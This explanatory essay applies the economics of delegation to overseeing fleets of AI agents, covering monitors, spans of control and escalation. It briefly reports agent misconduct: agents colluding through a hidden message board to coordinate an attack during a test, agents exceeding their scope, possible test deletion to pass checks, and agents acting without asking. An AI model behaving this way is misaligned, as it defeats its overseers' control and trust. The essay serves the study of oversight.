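# Centralized and delegated oversight of large fleets of AI agents

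## What does it mean to centralize or delegate the oversight of AI agents?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task over many steps with little or no human help. Some organizations now run hundreds or thousands of agents at once, and somebody has to decide what the agents may do, watch them, judge their work and stop them when something goes wrong. An organization can centralize this oversight in one office or delegate it to many overseers, each of whom looks after a few agents and understands their work. Firms face much the same choice with their employees, and economists have studied it for decades.

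### Agents and fleets

A program is an agent if it runs a model in a loop. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe a loop in which the model plans a step, acts through a tool, observes the result and repeats. A chatbot that answers one question and stops has no such loop. Software around the model, called the harness, turns the model's output into actions such as running a command or editing a file, and feeds the results back. A thousand copies of the same model can run with the same instructions, and each counts as a separate agent because it has its own record of what it has read and done.

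A fleet is a set of many agents that work at the same time and share resources, tasks or an owner. Usually, a lead agent divides the work and assigns the parts to helpers. *Claude Code Swarms* (Osmani, 2026) describes this as a setting that users can switch on in Claude Code, a coding product of the AI company Anthropic. The helpers need a place to put their work, which for code is usually a repository, a shared store of files that keeps every past version. They also need some way to find out what the others are doing, such as direct messages, a forum or a database. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports a run in which one lead and 999 helpers used a common database to claim tasks and leave notes. Agents can also affect each other without communicating directly, for example when one edits a shared file that others read.

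The figures for fleet size come mostly from companies' own accounts. Microsoft counts more than 100,000 agents in its internal systems. Many of those are presumably idle at any given moment, so the number better reflects how many agents a company must keep track of than how many work at once. The best figure for pace comes from *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026), which describes a system that the coding-tool company Cursor built for hundreds of simultaneous agents. At its peak, that system saves about 1,000 changes per second to a codebase. Its predecessor, from earlier the same year, peaked at about 1,000 per hour.

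Fleets have grown partly because models got better at long tasks and partly because dividing the work helps. Lin argues that a single agent on a large job tends to drift, either concentrating on the piece in front of it and losing the larger goal, or holding on to the goal and doing the piece badly. A fleet separates the two jobs, so planning agents never see the low-level detail and workers don't have to keep track of the plan. Dividing the work can also save money, since an expensive model can do the planning while cheap ones do the rest, and Cursor got similar quality from every mix it tried. *The New Science of Managing Agents* (Lattimer, Chong and colleagues, 2026) measured large gains from organization in a small test of 23 hard mathematics problems, using one model throughout. Independent agents solved 35%, a team of four solved 57%, and an arrangement that explored alternative ideas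 and then had a team check each promising answer solved 78%.

Reid and colleagues consulted insurers, financial firms, online marketplaces and startups in mid-2026 and found that organizations had many agents but rarely connected them on purpose. Coding was the main exception.

### An invented company with 10,000 agents

Coding is therefore the most realistic setting for an example. Imagine a company with 200 software teams. Each team runs 50 coding agents, one of which is the lead, so the company has 10,000 agents, all changing code in one shared repository. An engineer in each team knows what that team's agents should be doing and why. A small office at headquarters is responsible for the whole fleet. The teams build different products, but they share test machines, a computing budget and some code, such as the library that every product uses to log customers in. If each agent takes just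 one action a minute, the fleet takes 14.4 million actions a day.

The company owns all of these agents, which sets aside the harder case of agents that belong to different owners.

### Directing work and overseeing it

Oversight is the work of setting limits on agents, observing them, judging what they do, and stopping or correcting them. An overseer is any person, AI model or team that does some part of that work. A lead agent sits at the top of the team's chart, but its job is to decide who does what, which is different from oversight. One job can be done well while the other is done badly. For example, a helper can complete its assignment perfectly but copy customer records to the wrong place while doing so, or respect every limit but spend the day on a feature that nobody wanted.

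In the run that Martin describes, the lead handed out parts of the task while a separate program, called a monitor, checked every command and file edit before it took effect. A monitor is an AI model or program that reads agents' actions and flags or blocks some of them. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) also separate directing agents from overseeing them. They ask how many lead agents a given number of workers requires, and then how many agents a human expert can reliably oversee without fatigue and with an acceptably low error rate.

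Assigning work and setting limits are not perfectly separate. A lead agent that gives a helper access to only three files does both at once. A company can also give both jobs to the same agent, but the obvious worry is that an agent told to finish by Friday is a poor choice to decide whether its helpers may skip the slow tests.

### Four functions of oversight

Oversight includes setting limits, observing, and judging. Setting limits means deciding before the work starts which files an agent may change, which tools it may use, and how much it may spend. Observing means recording what agents do, and Tomašev and colleagues note that it can run continuously, at intervals, or only when an event triggers it. Judging means deciding whether an observed action was acceptable, which is often the hard part because the record alone may not settle it. For example, a log may show that an agent deleted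 a test without showing whether the agent was cheating by removing a failing test or cleaning up after the tested feature had been removed.

The fourth function is intervening, which covers blocking an action, pausing an agent, undoing its work or shutting it down. Plumb (2026), in *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending*, reports a survey in which 21% of enterprises had no way to halt an agent's runaway spending in real time. An overseer in that position can set a budget and conclude that an agent has exceeded it, but can't immediately stop the agent from spending more.

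Each function involves decision rights, the recognized power to make a given decision, such as approving an action or shutting an agent down. Oversight is centralized when one overseer holds the decision rights for the whole fleet, and delegated when overseers of single agents or small groups hold decision rights and report upward. The distinction depends on who can decide, not on where the software is located. If headquarters writes one rule and installs a copy next to each of the 10,000 agents, oversight is still centralized, because no team can change its copy.

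An organization can centralize some of the four functions and delegate others, or divide a single function between overseers. At Microsoft, employees and teams build their own agents within company-wide guardrails, while a central product called Agent 365 observes them all. Its registry, according to *Microsoft Puts Agent 365 to Work* (2026), lets administrators find agents that have no owner or that duplicate one another, which no single team could easily notice. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment that divided the judging. Forty-five agents searched 15 open-source software projects for security flaws and reviewed one another's findings, and a separate arbiter agent then made the final decision on whether each flaw was new and real.

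The hypothetical company might forbid all agents to touch live customer data (a central limit), keep one log of everything (central observation), let the team's engineer decide about the deleted test (delegated judgment), and let both the engineer and headquarters pause an agent. It could also reverse the arrangement for observation and judgment, so that teams keep their own logs and headquarters rules on the cases they send in. The functions are not fully independent, though, because headquarters could then judge only what the teams chose to report.

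### Four arrangements

In the simplest arrangement, everything goes to one central overseer. For the invented fleet, that is 14.4 million actions a day, too many for people to review by reading logs. In practice, a single overseer of a large fleet is an automated sorting system supported by a few people. *Microsoft Puts Agent 365 to Work* describes how Microsoft, whose deployment is too large for manual review to be practical, relies on rules, scripts and bulk actions, and prioritizes agents according to their permissions, connections to other systems and patterns of use.

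A hierarchy puts layers of overseers between headquarters and the agents. Each team's engineer, perhaps with the help of a monitor, watches 50 agents, and the 200 engineers report to headquarters. An overseer's span of control is the number of agents or lower overseers it watches directly, which here is 50 for each engineer and 200 for headquarters. The engineers handle most cases themselves and escalate the rest, which means passing a case to a higher overseer because it is unusual, serious or unclear. Some information or compliance is lost each time a report or an order passes through a layer, which economists call control loss.

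Agents can also check one another, with no overseer above them. In the coding fleet, no change would enter the shared repository until two agents from other teams had approved it. This has the advantage that the number of checkers grows with the number of agents. But the checkers may be too much alike, and a reviewer is unlikely to object to a choice it would have made itself. Lattimer and colleagues point out that agents whose models are identical or closely related often go wrong in the same places, so a second opinion from one of them is worth less than a second opinion from another person. A correlated failure occurs when many agents or monitors make the same error at once, often because they run on the same model. Anthropic saw a harmless version when 30 agents started work on a game at the same moment and 18 of them picked the same name for their working copy of the code.

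Some fleets combine these approaches. The search for security flaws used peer review at the lower level and a single arbiter at the top. Most large fleets will probably end up with some mixture, so the useful question is which decisions to centralize and which to delegate.

### Three problems for any arrangement

The first difficulty is information loss, meaning that an overseer may never receive what it needs to judge well. Much of this information is local knowledge, or facts about a task that are available where the work happens and hard to pass on. The reason for the deleted test is a small example. Information can be lost even without layers of reporting. Anthropic had groups of four agents, who were free to talk to each other, vote between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four shared favored the wrong option, and the decisive facts were held by individual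 agents. Groups running the model Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups on the other models between 17% and 36%. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Information loss is a reason to prefer overseers close to the work, because less has to be passed on to them.

Closeness helps less against local misbehavior, in which a single agent or its supervisor acts against what the organization wants. Economists use "bias" to mean the gap between the aims of an agent or overseer and those of the whole organization. Bias need not involve malice. For example, an engineer who cares mostly about their team's deadline is biased in this sense. Mascellino (2026), in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*, reports a survey by the research firm EMA in which about two thirds of enterprises had seen agents go beyond their intended scope. This suggests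 that the problem is common, though the figure counts enterprises rather than incidents and so doesn't give a rate per agent.

Misbehavior is harder to catch when it involves collusion, in which agents cooperate with each other or with their overseer against the interests of those they answer to. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson describes a case in which OpenAI's agents set up a hidden message board during a security test and coordinated an attack on another company. At least one agent cited its peers' actions as a reason to continue. OpenAI had switched off its monitoring systems for those tests, so the case cannot show whether a monitor would have caught the agents. Anderson concludes from this case that a group of agents can lack a safety property that each of its members has.

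A coordination failure is a bad joint result of choices that each looked reasonable alone, and it can happen without any bias. Two teams in the invented company might each change the shared login library on the same afternoon. Each change passes its own team's tests, but together they lock every customer out. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to get jobs through a system of limited capacity and had no other means to coordinate, so they set up programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. An overseer watching one agent would have seen it repeatedly request a slot in a busy queue, but would have had to look at the whole queue to see why it was busy.

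Coordination among agents can sometimes be improved without a central authority. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) simulated four settings in which several users shared a resource. In all four, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everybody. When the agents shared a budget, a designated team leader and clearly stated priorities helped. When they were putting together a group food order, a simple rule helped: no agent could place the order until it had read its messages.

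## When do firms keep decisions at the top, and when do they delegate them?

The economic theory of delegation is mainly about two problems. A boss who makes a decision herself may lack facts that her subordinate has, but if she lets him decide, he may use those facts to get something she doesn't want. Firms tend to delegate when the missing facts would do more damage than the conflicting aims, and to centralize otherwise. Economists call them the principal and the agent, but "boss" and "subordinate" are less confusing when some of the subordinates are AI agents.

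### Knowledge on the spot

The case for delegation goes back to Hayek (1945), who argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* against central planning of whole economies, on the ground that no planner could have the necessary facts. Much useful knowledge concerns particular times and places, such as an idle machine or a ship about to sail half empty. The people nearby know these things, but their knowledge is useful only if they can act on it or if the person who decides involves them.

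Hayek argued that reports to a central authority can omit details that a decision may depend on, because the authority has to work with statistics, which lump together items that differ in location, quality and other ways. For example, headquarters in the invented company with 10,000 coding agents might learn that agents deleted 340 tests last week. That number would be accurate but nearly useless, because it doesn't separate legitimate cleanup from cheating.

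The argument for delegation depends on conditions changing from day to day, so that facts are out of date by the time they reach the top. If a plan could stay fixed for years, a central office could take its time collecting the facts. When hundreds of agents are changing the same code, much of what anybody knows about it is soon out of date.

Hayek saw that local knowledge isn't enough on its own, because the "man on the spot" also has to fit his decisions into a larger system that he can't see. In a market, prices give him much of the information he needs. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and buyers use less of it without needing to know why. Most decisions inside a firm have no such price, so the need to coordinate divisions is a common argument for centralizing. A market also gives people a reason to use their knowledge well, since the shipper who fills an empty hold keeps the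 profit. An employee with the same knowledge may prefer to use it for something other than the firm's profit.

### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A boss may always overrule her subordinate, but if she knows little about the options and her interests don't clash too badly with his, she will approve whatever he proposes, because her own choice could easily be worse. The subordinate then has real authority, even though formal authority remains with the boss.

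In their model, a firm can carry out one of several projects that look alike at first. The boss and the subordinate each put effort into finding out what the projects are worth. If the boss finds out, she picks her favorite. If only the subordinate finds out, he proposes his favorite and she approves it. If neither finds out, they do nothing, because some of the projects would be disastrous.

The subordinate's research therefore affects the choice only when the boss is uninformed. The more she investigates, the less reason he has to do so, and this can leave her worse off. For example, suppose that her favorite project is worth 1 to her and that his favorite is worth 0.8 to her on average. If she never investigates, 90% of the time he learns what the projects are worth, so she gets 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If she investigates and succeeds 30% of the time, his findings matter in only 70% of cases,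 and if his effort falls in proportion, he succeeds 63% of the time. She then gets 1 in 30% of cases and an average of 0.63 × 0.8 in the rest, or about 0.65 overall, which is less than if she had not investigated. She would have to succeed in about 61% of cases to break even, even ignoring her extra effort.

A boss can avoid this by giving up formal authority, which is in effect a credible promise not to overrule. Her subordinate then takes more initiative, but she loses control. Aghion and Tirole conclude that she is more likely to delegate a decision if it matters little to her, if it matters a lot to the subordinate, if she can trust him with it, or if it is too new for her to have much experience with it. Firms tend to keep a decision at the top when it affects other divisions. Headquarters usually handles advertising and bargaining with unions, for example, while divisions run their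 own manufacturing and purchasing. By the same reasoning, the invented company should let each team rule on its own deleted tests but keep control of the login library that every product uses.

The argument against too much checking doesn't apply when everybody knows in advance which actions are wrong. Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with the monitoring of embezzlement or tax fraud, where more checking simply makes people behave better. Overseers of AI agents face both situations. Redesigning a database resembles choosing a project, so heavy checking could discourage good work on it. Checking whether agents copy customer records to a forbidden place has no such drawback, because that resembles embezzlement.

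Who holds authority also affects what subordinates tell their boss. A subordinate who expects his boss to overrule him may withhold information if their aims are far apart, but he has good reason to share it if their aims are close. A boss with many subordinates or little time approves more proposals without examining them, so real authority moves down to her subordinates even if she keeps formal authority. The invented company's headquarters may have formal authority over 14.4 million agent actions a day, but it can have real authority over very few of them unless it automates most of the judging.

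### Asking for advice or handing over the decision

If the subordinate already knows the facts, the boss doesn't have to worry about his effort to learn them. She can either let him decide or ask for his advice and decide herself. In *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, Dessein (2002) modeled the advice as cheap talk, meaning that the subordinate faces no direct penalty for lying and the boss can't check what he says. He showed that she should delegate unless their conflict of interest is large relative to her own uncertainty.

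Suppose headquarters has to decide how much computing time a team's agents may use on a job, on a scale from 0 to 1. Every amount is equally likely to be the right one, and only the team's engineer knows which it is. Headquarters' loss is the square of the error, so an error of 0.2 is four times as bad as an error of 0.1. Because the team doesn't pay for the computing, the engineer always wants 0.1 more than the right amount. Headquarters knows about this bias of 0.1.

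If headquarters delegates, the team uses 0.1 too much on every job, so the loss is 0.1², or 0.01.

If headquarters asks for advice, it can't take exact figures at face value. An engineer who knew that headquarters believed every figure would add 0.1, headquarters would learn to subtract 0.1, and the engineer would then add more. Only a vague report can be credible, such as "small job" or "large job", and the line between the two has to be where an engineer right on it has no reason to lie. That line is at 0.3. Headquarters then grants 0.15 to small jobs and 0.65 to large ones, and an engineer who needs 0.3 would like 0.4, which is halfway between the two grants. If the line were at 0.5, headquarters would grant 0.25 to small jobs and 0.75 to large ones. An engineer who needs 0.45 would like 0.55, which is closer to 0.75, and so would call the job large.

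The remaining loss comes from treating all the jobs in a group alike. When the right amounts are spread evenly over a range and headquarters picks the middle, the average squared error is the range's width squared, divided by 12. This gives 0.0075 for the small jobs, whose range is 0.3 wide, and about 0.041 for the large ones, whose range is 0.7 wide. Since 30% of jobs are small and 70% are large, the average loss is about 0.031, three times the loss under delegation. The engineer can't credibly divide jobs into three groups, because with a bias of 0.1 each group has to be 0.4 wider than the one below it, and three groups like that don't fit between 0 and 1.

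Now suppose the bias is 0.3. Even an engineer who needs almost nothing would like 0.3, which is closer to the 0.5 or more granted for a "large" job than to the tiny amount granted for a "small" one. Every engineer therefore calls every job large, and the report carries no information. Headquarters' best option is then to grant 0.5 every time, for an average loss of 1/12, or about 0.083. Delegating gives a loss of 0.3², or 0.09, so headquarters should decide for itself, though the difference is small.

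The two arrangements perform equally well at a bias of about 0.29, and delegation is always better below that in this example. Kolotilin, Li and Li (2013), in *Optimal Limited Authority for Principal*, note that when all states are equally likely, delegation beats any advice that carries information. A small bias harms advice much more than it harms delegated decisions, because a bias of 0.1 shifts each decision by 0.1 but reduces a precise report to one of two messages.

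Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually makes the boss worse off, unless the conflict is extreme. This is probably because a subordinate who expects a veto makes proposals he thinks the boss will accept, so they reveal less of what he knows.

These results assume that the boss knows the subordinate's bias. *Communication Breakdown* (Rush, Smirnov and Wait, 2010) found that when she doesn't, asking the subordinate for advice can be better than delegating the decision. Advice may also work better when the boss has some information of her own. Both exceptions are relevant to AI agents, whose aims are uncertain and whose actions leave records.

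### Freedom within limits

A boss can keep partial control by ruling out some decisions in advance and letting the subordinate choose freely among the rest. Holmström showed in 1984 that a boss does best this way if she can commit to it. Economists call the permitted choices a delegation set.

In the computing example, the best delegation set is a cap. With a bias of 0.1, headquarters should let the engineer take any amount up to 0.9. The engineer hits the cap whenever the right amount is above 0.8. Right amounts between 0.8 and 1 average 0.9, which is what headquarters would grant if it knew only that the right amount was somewhere in that range. With a bias of 0.3, the same reasoning gives a cap of 0.7.

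| Who decides | Average loss, bias 0.1 | Average loss, bias 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters, without advice | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Headquarters, after advice | 0.031 | 0.083 |
| Engineer, freely | 0.010 | 0.090 |
| Engineer, up to the best cap | 0.0087 | 0.054 |

The cap makes little difference when the bias is small, but when the bias is large, it can determine whether delegation is worthwhile. Delegation is better than deciding without advice up to a bias of 0.29 if there is no cap, and up to 0.5 if there is one.

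An AI agent's permissions are a delegation set that software enforces. Firms used such sets long before they had AI agents. Kolotilin and colleagues mention business software that blocks certain decisions, such as trading a product at certain prices. A spending limit fits the theory most closely, because more spending is more suspicious and a single number can express the limit. Permission to delete tests fits less well, because a delegation set allows or forbids an option in every situation. The company could let an agent delete a test only after somebody has removed the feature that the test covers, but that requires a program that can recognize the removal.

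Tanner (2018), in *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias*, studied a boss who doesn't know how biased her subordinates are. If she dislikes large errors strongly enough, she does best to give all of them the same cap, however many there are. This is a point in favor of company-wide permissions for agents, where headquarters would set the limits and teams would decide within them.

People seem to understand limits better than they understand delegation. In *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026) ran a laboratory experiment in which a manager needed one of three projects carried out and only a worker knew the circumstances. The two usually wanted the same project, but sometimes their preferences were opposed. The manager could ask the worker for advice or delegate the choice, with the option of excluding some projects. Given the experiment's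 payoffs, a manager who delegates should exclude nothing if the chance of conflict is below 30%, exclude the project the worker prefers in a conflict if the chance is between 30% and about 48%, and leave only one project above that.

Managers who delegated imposed tighter limits when conflict was more likely, but their choice between advice and delegation showed no clear relationship to the chance of conflict, and they often kept the decision for themselves. Advice was more useful than the simplest version of the theory predicts, because workers almost always told the truth when interests matched. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof think a modest number of trusting managers may be enough to sustain this honesty, since such managers make it worthwhile for even a strategic worker to tell the truth. It would be risky to assume the same of a headquarters that receives reports from AI agents.

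### Evidence from firms

Data on real firms mostly support the theory, though they don't allow as sharp a test as laboratory experiments do. A boss who can learn about a technology from other firms' experience depends less on her own managers, so firms should delegate more when few others have tried what they are doing. Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues tested this in *Technology, Information, and the Decentralization of the Firm* (2007), using three data sets of French and British firms from the 1990s. They found that firms close to the technological frontier, young firms and firms in more varied environments were more likely to delegate.

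How much firms delegate also depends on trust. In *The Organization of Firms Across Countries* (2012), Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen measured how much say plant managers had over investment, hiring, production and sales at almost 4,000 firms in the United States, Europe and Asia. Firms with headquarters in high-trust regions delegated more. Because these regions differ from others in many ways, they also compared subsidiaries within multinational companies. Subsidiaries had more freedom when there was more trust between their host country and the parent's home country. In Dessein's terms, higher trust probably means a lower expected bias.

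A recession could favor delegation, because local conditions change quickly, or centralization, because headquarters may need to force painful cuts. *Turbulence, Firm Decentralization, and Growth in Bad Times* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2021) compares firms before and after the 2008 financial crisis, using data from ten wealthy countries and from US plants. In the industries hit hardest, firms that had already given more power to plant managers did better than centralized ones. Hayek would have expected this, because local knowledge is most valuable when conditions change.

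None of these studies assigned decision rights at random, so firms that delegate may differ from other firms in unmeasured ways. The studies also measure growth and how much freedom managers have, rather than misconduct. They therefore provide stronger evidence for the value of local knowledge than for the safety of delegation.

### What carries over to AI agents

*Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (Xian, Gabison and colleagues, 2025) compares firms with systems of AI agents. In a firm, management sets the goals, while contracts and the balance of risk and reward shape what employees do. With AI agents, users or providers set the goals, and a reward function, the formula that scores behavior, replaces the contract.

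Aghion and Tirole argue against overruling employees too often, because an employee whose proposals keep getting rejected stops preparing them carefully. This argument is weaker for AI agents, which have no wages or careers. An agent will usually investigate as thoroughly as its instructions and training lead it to, whether or not its last proposal was accepted, though it could learn to prepare less carefully if its training rewarded only accepted proposals. The engineers who watch the agents are still employees, however. If headquarters regularly reverses an engineer's rulings on deleted tests, the engineer will probably stop reading the logs.

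Bias is easier to measure in agents than in employees because agents can be copied. A company can give copies of an agent the same job 100 times, changing one detail at a time, and see which way their choices lean. An employee would remember the previous attempts. The test is informative only if the agent behaves the same way in real work. But copies also share biases, so their errors add up. If 200 lead agents run on the same model and each asks for 0.1 too much computing time, the shared budget runs out. Errors may partly cancel among 200 engineers with different biases, because some will ask for too much and others for too little.

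A company can also try to change the bias, with new instructions or more training. *Bayesian Persuasion under Bias Management*, a 2026 paper on the control of biased subordinates, adds this to the two tools that economists usually study, which are limiting a subordinate's options and controlling what information people have. Firms similarly select and train employees, but they can't edit them. In the computing example, the loss from free delegation is the square of the bias, so halving a bias of 0.3 reduces the loss from 0.09 to 0.0225, and delegation becomes much better than a decision by headquarters.

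Logs affect the choice between advice and delegation. Advice fails in Dessein's model because the boss can't check it. Aghion and Tirole call information hard if the other party can verify it at no cost and soft if not. A complete log turns many of an agent's statements into hard information. An agent that reports that all tests passed can't easily mislead an overseer who can look up the results or replay the run. Headquarters can then rely on reports it couldn't trust from an equally biased employee. The information still isn't completely hard, because somebody has to read the log and judge the action.

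Delegation makes more sense when work can be undone. Aghion and Tirole describe an intermediate arrangement in which a subordinate starts a project without approval and the boss reviews it later, stopping it only if the loss is large enough to justify the cost of stopping. In a firm that cost can be high, because the subordinate may already have hired people and signed contracts. Undoing a code change often takes almost no effort, since the company can restore an earlier version. The company can therefore let agents make reversible changes without approval and correct the bad ones afterward. This doesn't work for a payment, an email to a customer or a leaked record. It also works less well for code if other agents build on a bad change before anyone notices the problem.

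### Can AI bring local knowledge to the center?

Hayek thought that local knowledge could never be available to a single mind. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that advanced AI undermines this claim in two ways. It turns know-how that once existed only in people's heads into data, for example by extracting the habits of expert workers from transcripts. It also lets a central office process far more information than any group of managers could. In their example, a shopkeeper might once have known best how loyal a customer was to peppermint ice cream, but Walmart's central systems can now learn this from sales data.

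They model a headquarters and a number of local managers. Central control multiplies the value of a manager's effort by λ, because headquarters can make the managers' decisions fit together. Without headquarters, a manager's effort has a fraction α of the value it would have with it. If there are N managers and headquarters can keep track of only K of them, central control is certain to be better when

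λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

If α is 0.3 and headquarters can keep track of all 200 of the invented company's teams, central control outperforms delegation as long as coordination raises the value of the teams' effort by a little over 30%. If headquarters can keep track of only 20, meeting the formula's condition requires coordination to multiply that value by about 13. Central control might still do better with less, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. The example shows how much depends on K, and the core of the argument is that AI raises K.

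The model includes the α term because managers work harder to learn about their business when they own it and could continue without headquarters. AI agents own nothing and can't leave, so this reason for local control mostly disappears for a fleet. The limit on what headquarters can process remains. Even with α at zero, a headquarters that can follow only 20 of 200 teams would need a tenfold gain from coordination to justify centralizing.

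Computers have already centralized some decisions. In the 1980s, the cookie chain Mrs. Fields used software at headquarters to tell each store when to mix dough, which varieties to bake and when to hand out free samples. Its co-founder said managers were there to carry out the plan rather than make it. From 1987, Walmart linked all its stores to headquarters by satellite, and central managers decided what each store would stock. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also cite the market share of the four largest US retailers, which rose from less than 15% in the 1970s to more than 40%. That is weaker evidence of centralization, since a large firm can delegate a lot internally. The cookie stores are more persuasive, but they sold similar products under similar conditions, and sales figures captured most of what mattered.

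Some knowledge is still difficult to centralize. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list skills that are hard to put into words, rare situations with little data, unforeseen events, and decisions that have to be made faster than a signal can travel. They add that local control may have an advantage in turbulent periods, which agrees with the evidence from the financial crisis. They expect these cases to make up a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves.

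For a fleet of agents, speed and volume are probably harder obstacles to overcome. The models that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe could read up to about a million tokens (words or parts of words) at once. If the log of each action is 100 tokens long, a million tokens cover one minute of the invented fleet's work. Headquarters could run 1,440 copies of a model to read a whole day's logs, but each would cover only one minute, and the copies would have to report to one another. Search tools help if an overseer knows what to look for, but otherwise the knowledge is dispersed again, now among the overseers.

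Some of the relevant information isn't in the logs. An agent may have just deleted a feature's test because a customer told the engineer an hour ago that the feature is no longer needed. Headquarters can ask the engineer why the test was deleted, but it is then relying on advice again, and the engineer's bias matters as much as before.

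## How many agents can one overseer watch, and what do extra layers cost?

If headquarters can't follow every agent itself, it needs overseers below it. How many it needs depends on their span of control, which is the number of agents each one watches. A smaller span gives each overseer more time per agent, but it requires more overseers, who then need overseers of their own. Information can disappear at each added layer.

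### Span and layers

Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, used control loss to explain why firms don't grow forever. In his model, every boss has the same number of subordinates, and each subordinate carries out only a fixed fraction of what the boss intended. The losses compound with each level. If the fraction is 0.9, people two levels below the top carry out 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, of what the top boss intended. If each boss has 10 subordinates, each new layer multiplies the number of workers by 10 but the useful work by only 9. The wage bill grows with the number of workers, so another layer eventually adds more to costs than to revenue.

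Williamson cited an experiment by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett as evidence that messages degrade. People copied a drawing of an owl, each from the previous person's copy, and the drawing ended up as a recognizable cat.

Reports can degrade on the way up in the same way. Suppose the invented company oversees its 10,000 agents with a span of 10 at every level. It needs 1,111 overseers in four layers: 1,000 watch the agents, 100 watch those overseers, 10 watch the 100, and one watches the 10. Each of the three lower layers summarizes what it knows for the layer above. If each summary keeps 90% of the important information, about 73% reaches the top. With a span of 100, the company needs only 101 overseers, and 90% reaches the top after a single summary, but each overseer in the bottom layer has to watch 100 agents instead of 10.

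| Arrangement for 10,000 agents | Overseers | Summaries | Share of what matters that reaches the top | Daily actions per first-level overseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Span of 10 at every level | 1,111 | 3 | 73% | 14,400 |
| 50 agents per engineer, 200 engineers under headquarters | 201 | 1 | 90% | 72,000 |
| Span of 100 at every level | 101 | 1 | 90% | 144,000 |

These percentages apply only to what the first-level overseers notice. In an eight-hour day, an overseer of 10 agents has two seconds for each action, and an overseer of 100 has a fifth of a second. The top learns more from the tall hierarchy unless an overseer of 100 agents notices at least 81% of what an overseer of 10 would notice about the same agents (0.73 divided by 0.9). People who read actions one at a time would manage about 10%, so with them the top learns much more from the tall hierarchy, though it takes eleven times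 the staff. AI monitors that read every action might notice almost as much when watching 100 agents as when watching 10. In that case, the flat hierarchy is cheaper and the top learns more from it.

The comparison also depends on how much each summary keeps. At 99%, the tall hierarchy delivers 97% and the flat one 99%, so the extra layers hardly matter. At 70%, the tall hierarchy delivers only 34% and the flat one 70%.

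Unlike in Williamson's firm, headquarters in a fleet can install the same rule alongside all 10,000 agents, without middle managers rewording it. Orders still degrade if lead agents pass them on in ordinary language. After two retellings, "Never open live customer data" can become "be careful with customer data".

Reports are harder to protect, because they are meant to leave things out. But summarizing a log doesn't destroy it, so an overseer three layers up can still open the original. Control loss in a fleet therefore happens mostly because overseers don't check the logs. The loss may also compound less than in the calculation, which assumes that each summary drops facts independently. If the same model writes all three summaries, a fact that is in the first will probably be in the rest, and the share that reaches the top will be closer to 90% than to 73%. But if the model wrongly treats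 a fact as unimportant, it will probably drop that fact from every team's report.

### Passing up only the exceptions

Overseers don't have to report on everything. *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (Garicano, 2000) models a firm in which workers learn to solve common problems and pass the rest to specialists, who pass on whatever they can't solve either. This reduces how much people have to learn, because only a few experts need to know how to solve rare problems. It also explains why hierarchies narrow toward the top, since few problems get that far. The drawback is that each question takes up the recipient's time, even if they don't know the answer.

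Suppose an engineer has 480 minutes a day, each agent runs into 20 doubtful cases a day, and each case takes the engineer two minutes. Each agent then needs 40 minutes, so the engineer can oversee 12 agents. If the agents or their monitor settle 80% of the cases correctly, each agent needs only eight minutes and the engineer can oversee 60. At 90%, the engineer can oversee 120. The invented company's engineers, who have 50 agents each, can keep up only if the agents or their monitor correctly settle at least 76% of cases, and at 76% the remaining cases fill the engineers' whole day.

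In Garicano's model, workers ask for help more and learn less when communication gets easier, but easier learning lets them solve more problems themselves. Better AI models should likewise let the agents in a fleet solve more problems themselves, so each overseer can watch more agents and the fleet perhaps needs fewer layers.

Escalation saves a great deal of reading, but it doesn't avoid control loss. The model assumes that a worker who can't solve a problem knows it, but an agent that wrongly believes it is allowed to delete a test has no reason to ask anybody. Exceptions can also get lost for the same reason that facts get lost in a summary. If three levels each recognize 90% of the cases they should pass on, only 73% of the cases that belong at the top get there.

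Some evidence suggests that agents ask too rarely. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) used an AI classifier to search 163,487 Reddit posts about agents and found 6,623 descriptions of agents failing the people they worked for. In 276 of them, an agent took a consequential step without asking. In 81, it asked when it should have gone ahead. People are probably more likely to post about a deleted database than an unnecessary question, so the true ratio could be quite different. But the complaints show that agents make both errors, and a rule that reduces one will often increase the other.

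A common rule is to escalate whenever the AI is unsure. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that the best way to divide cases between an AI and people was to automate those where the AI was confident and send people the rest. Also showing people the AI's prediction added almost nothing, partly because they made less effort when the prediction looked confident. The policy works only if confidence is a good guide to accuracy. Mittal and colleagues described various failures to experienced users of agents, and 13 of the 17 who read about agents sounding overconfident said they had experienced this.

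The company can instead decide in advance what counts as an exception. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, use the example of an agent that handles a research leader's email. If she approves every reply, the agent saves her little work, but if she looks only at overall patterns, she will miss a single message that reveals a confidential result. They propose that she set rules and escalation conditions before the agent starts, then inspect its record and revise the conditions. For the coding fleet, a condition might be that any change to the login library goes to headquarters, however sure the agent is. Such a condition doesn't rely on an agent's judgment of its own work, but it covers only what somebody thought of, so the company has to add another after each surprise.

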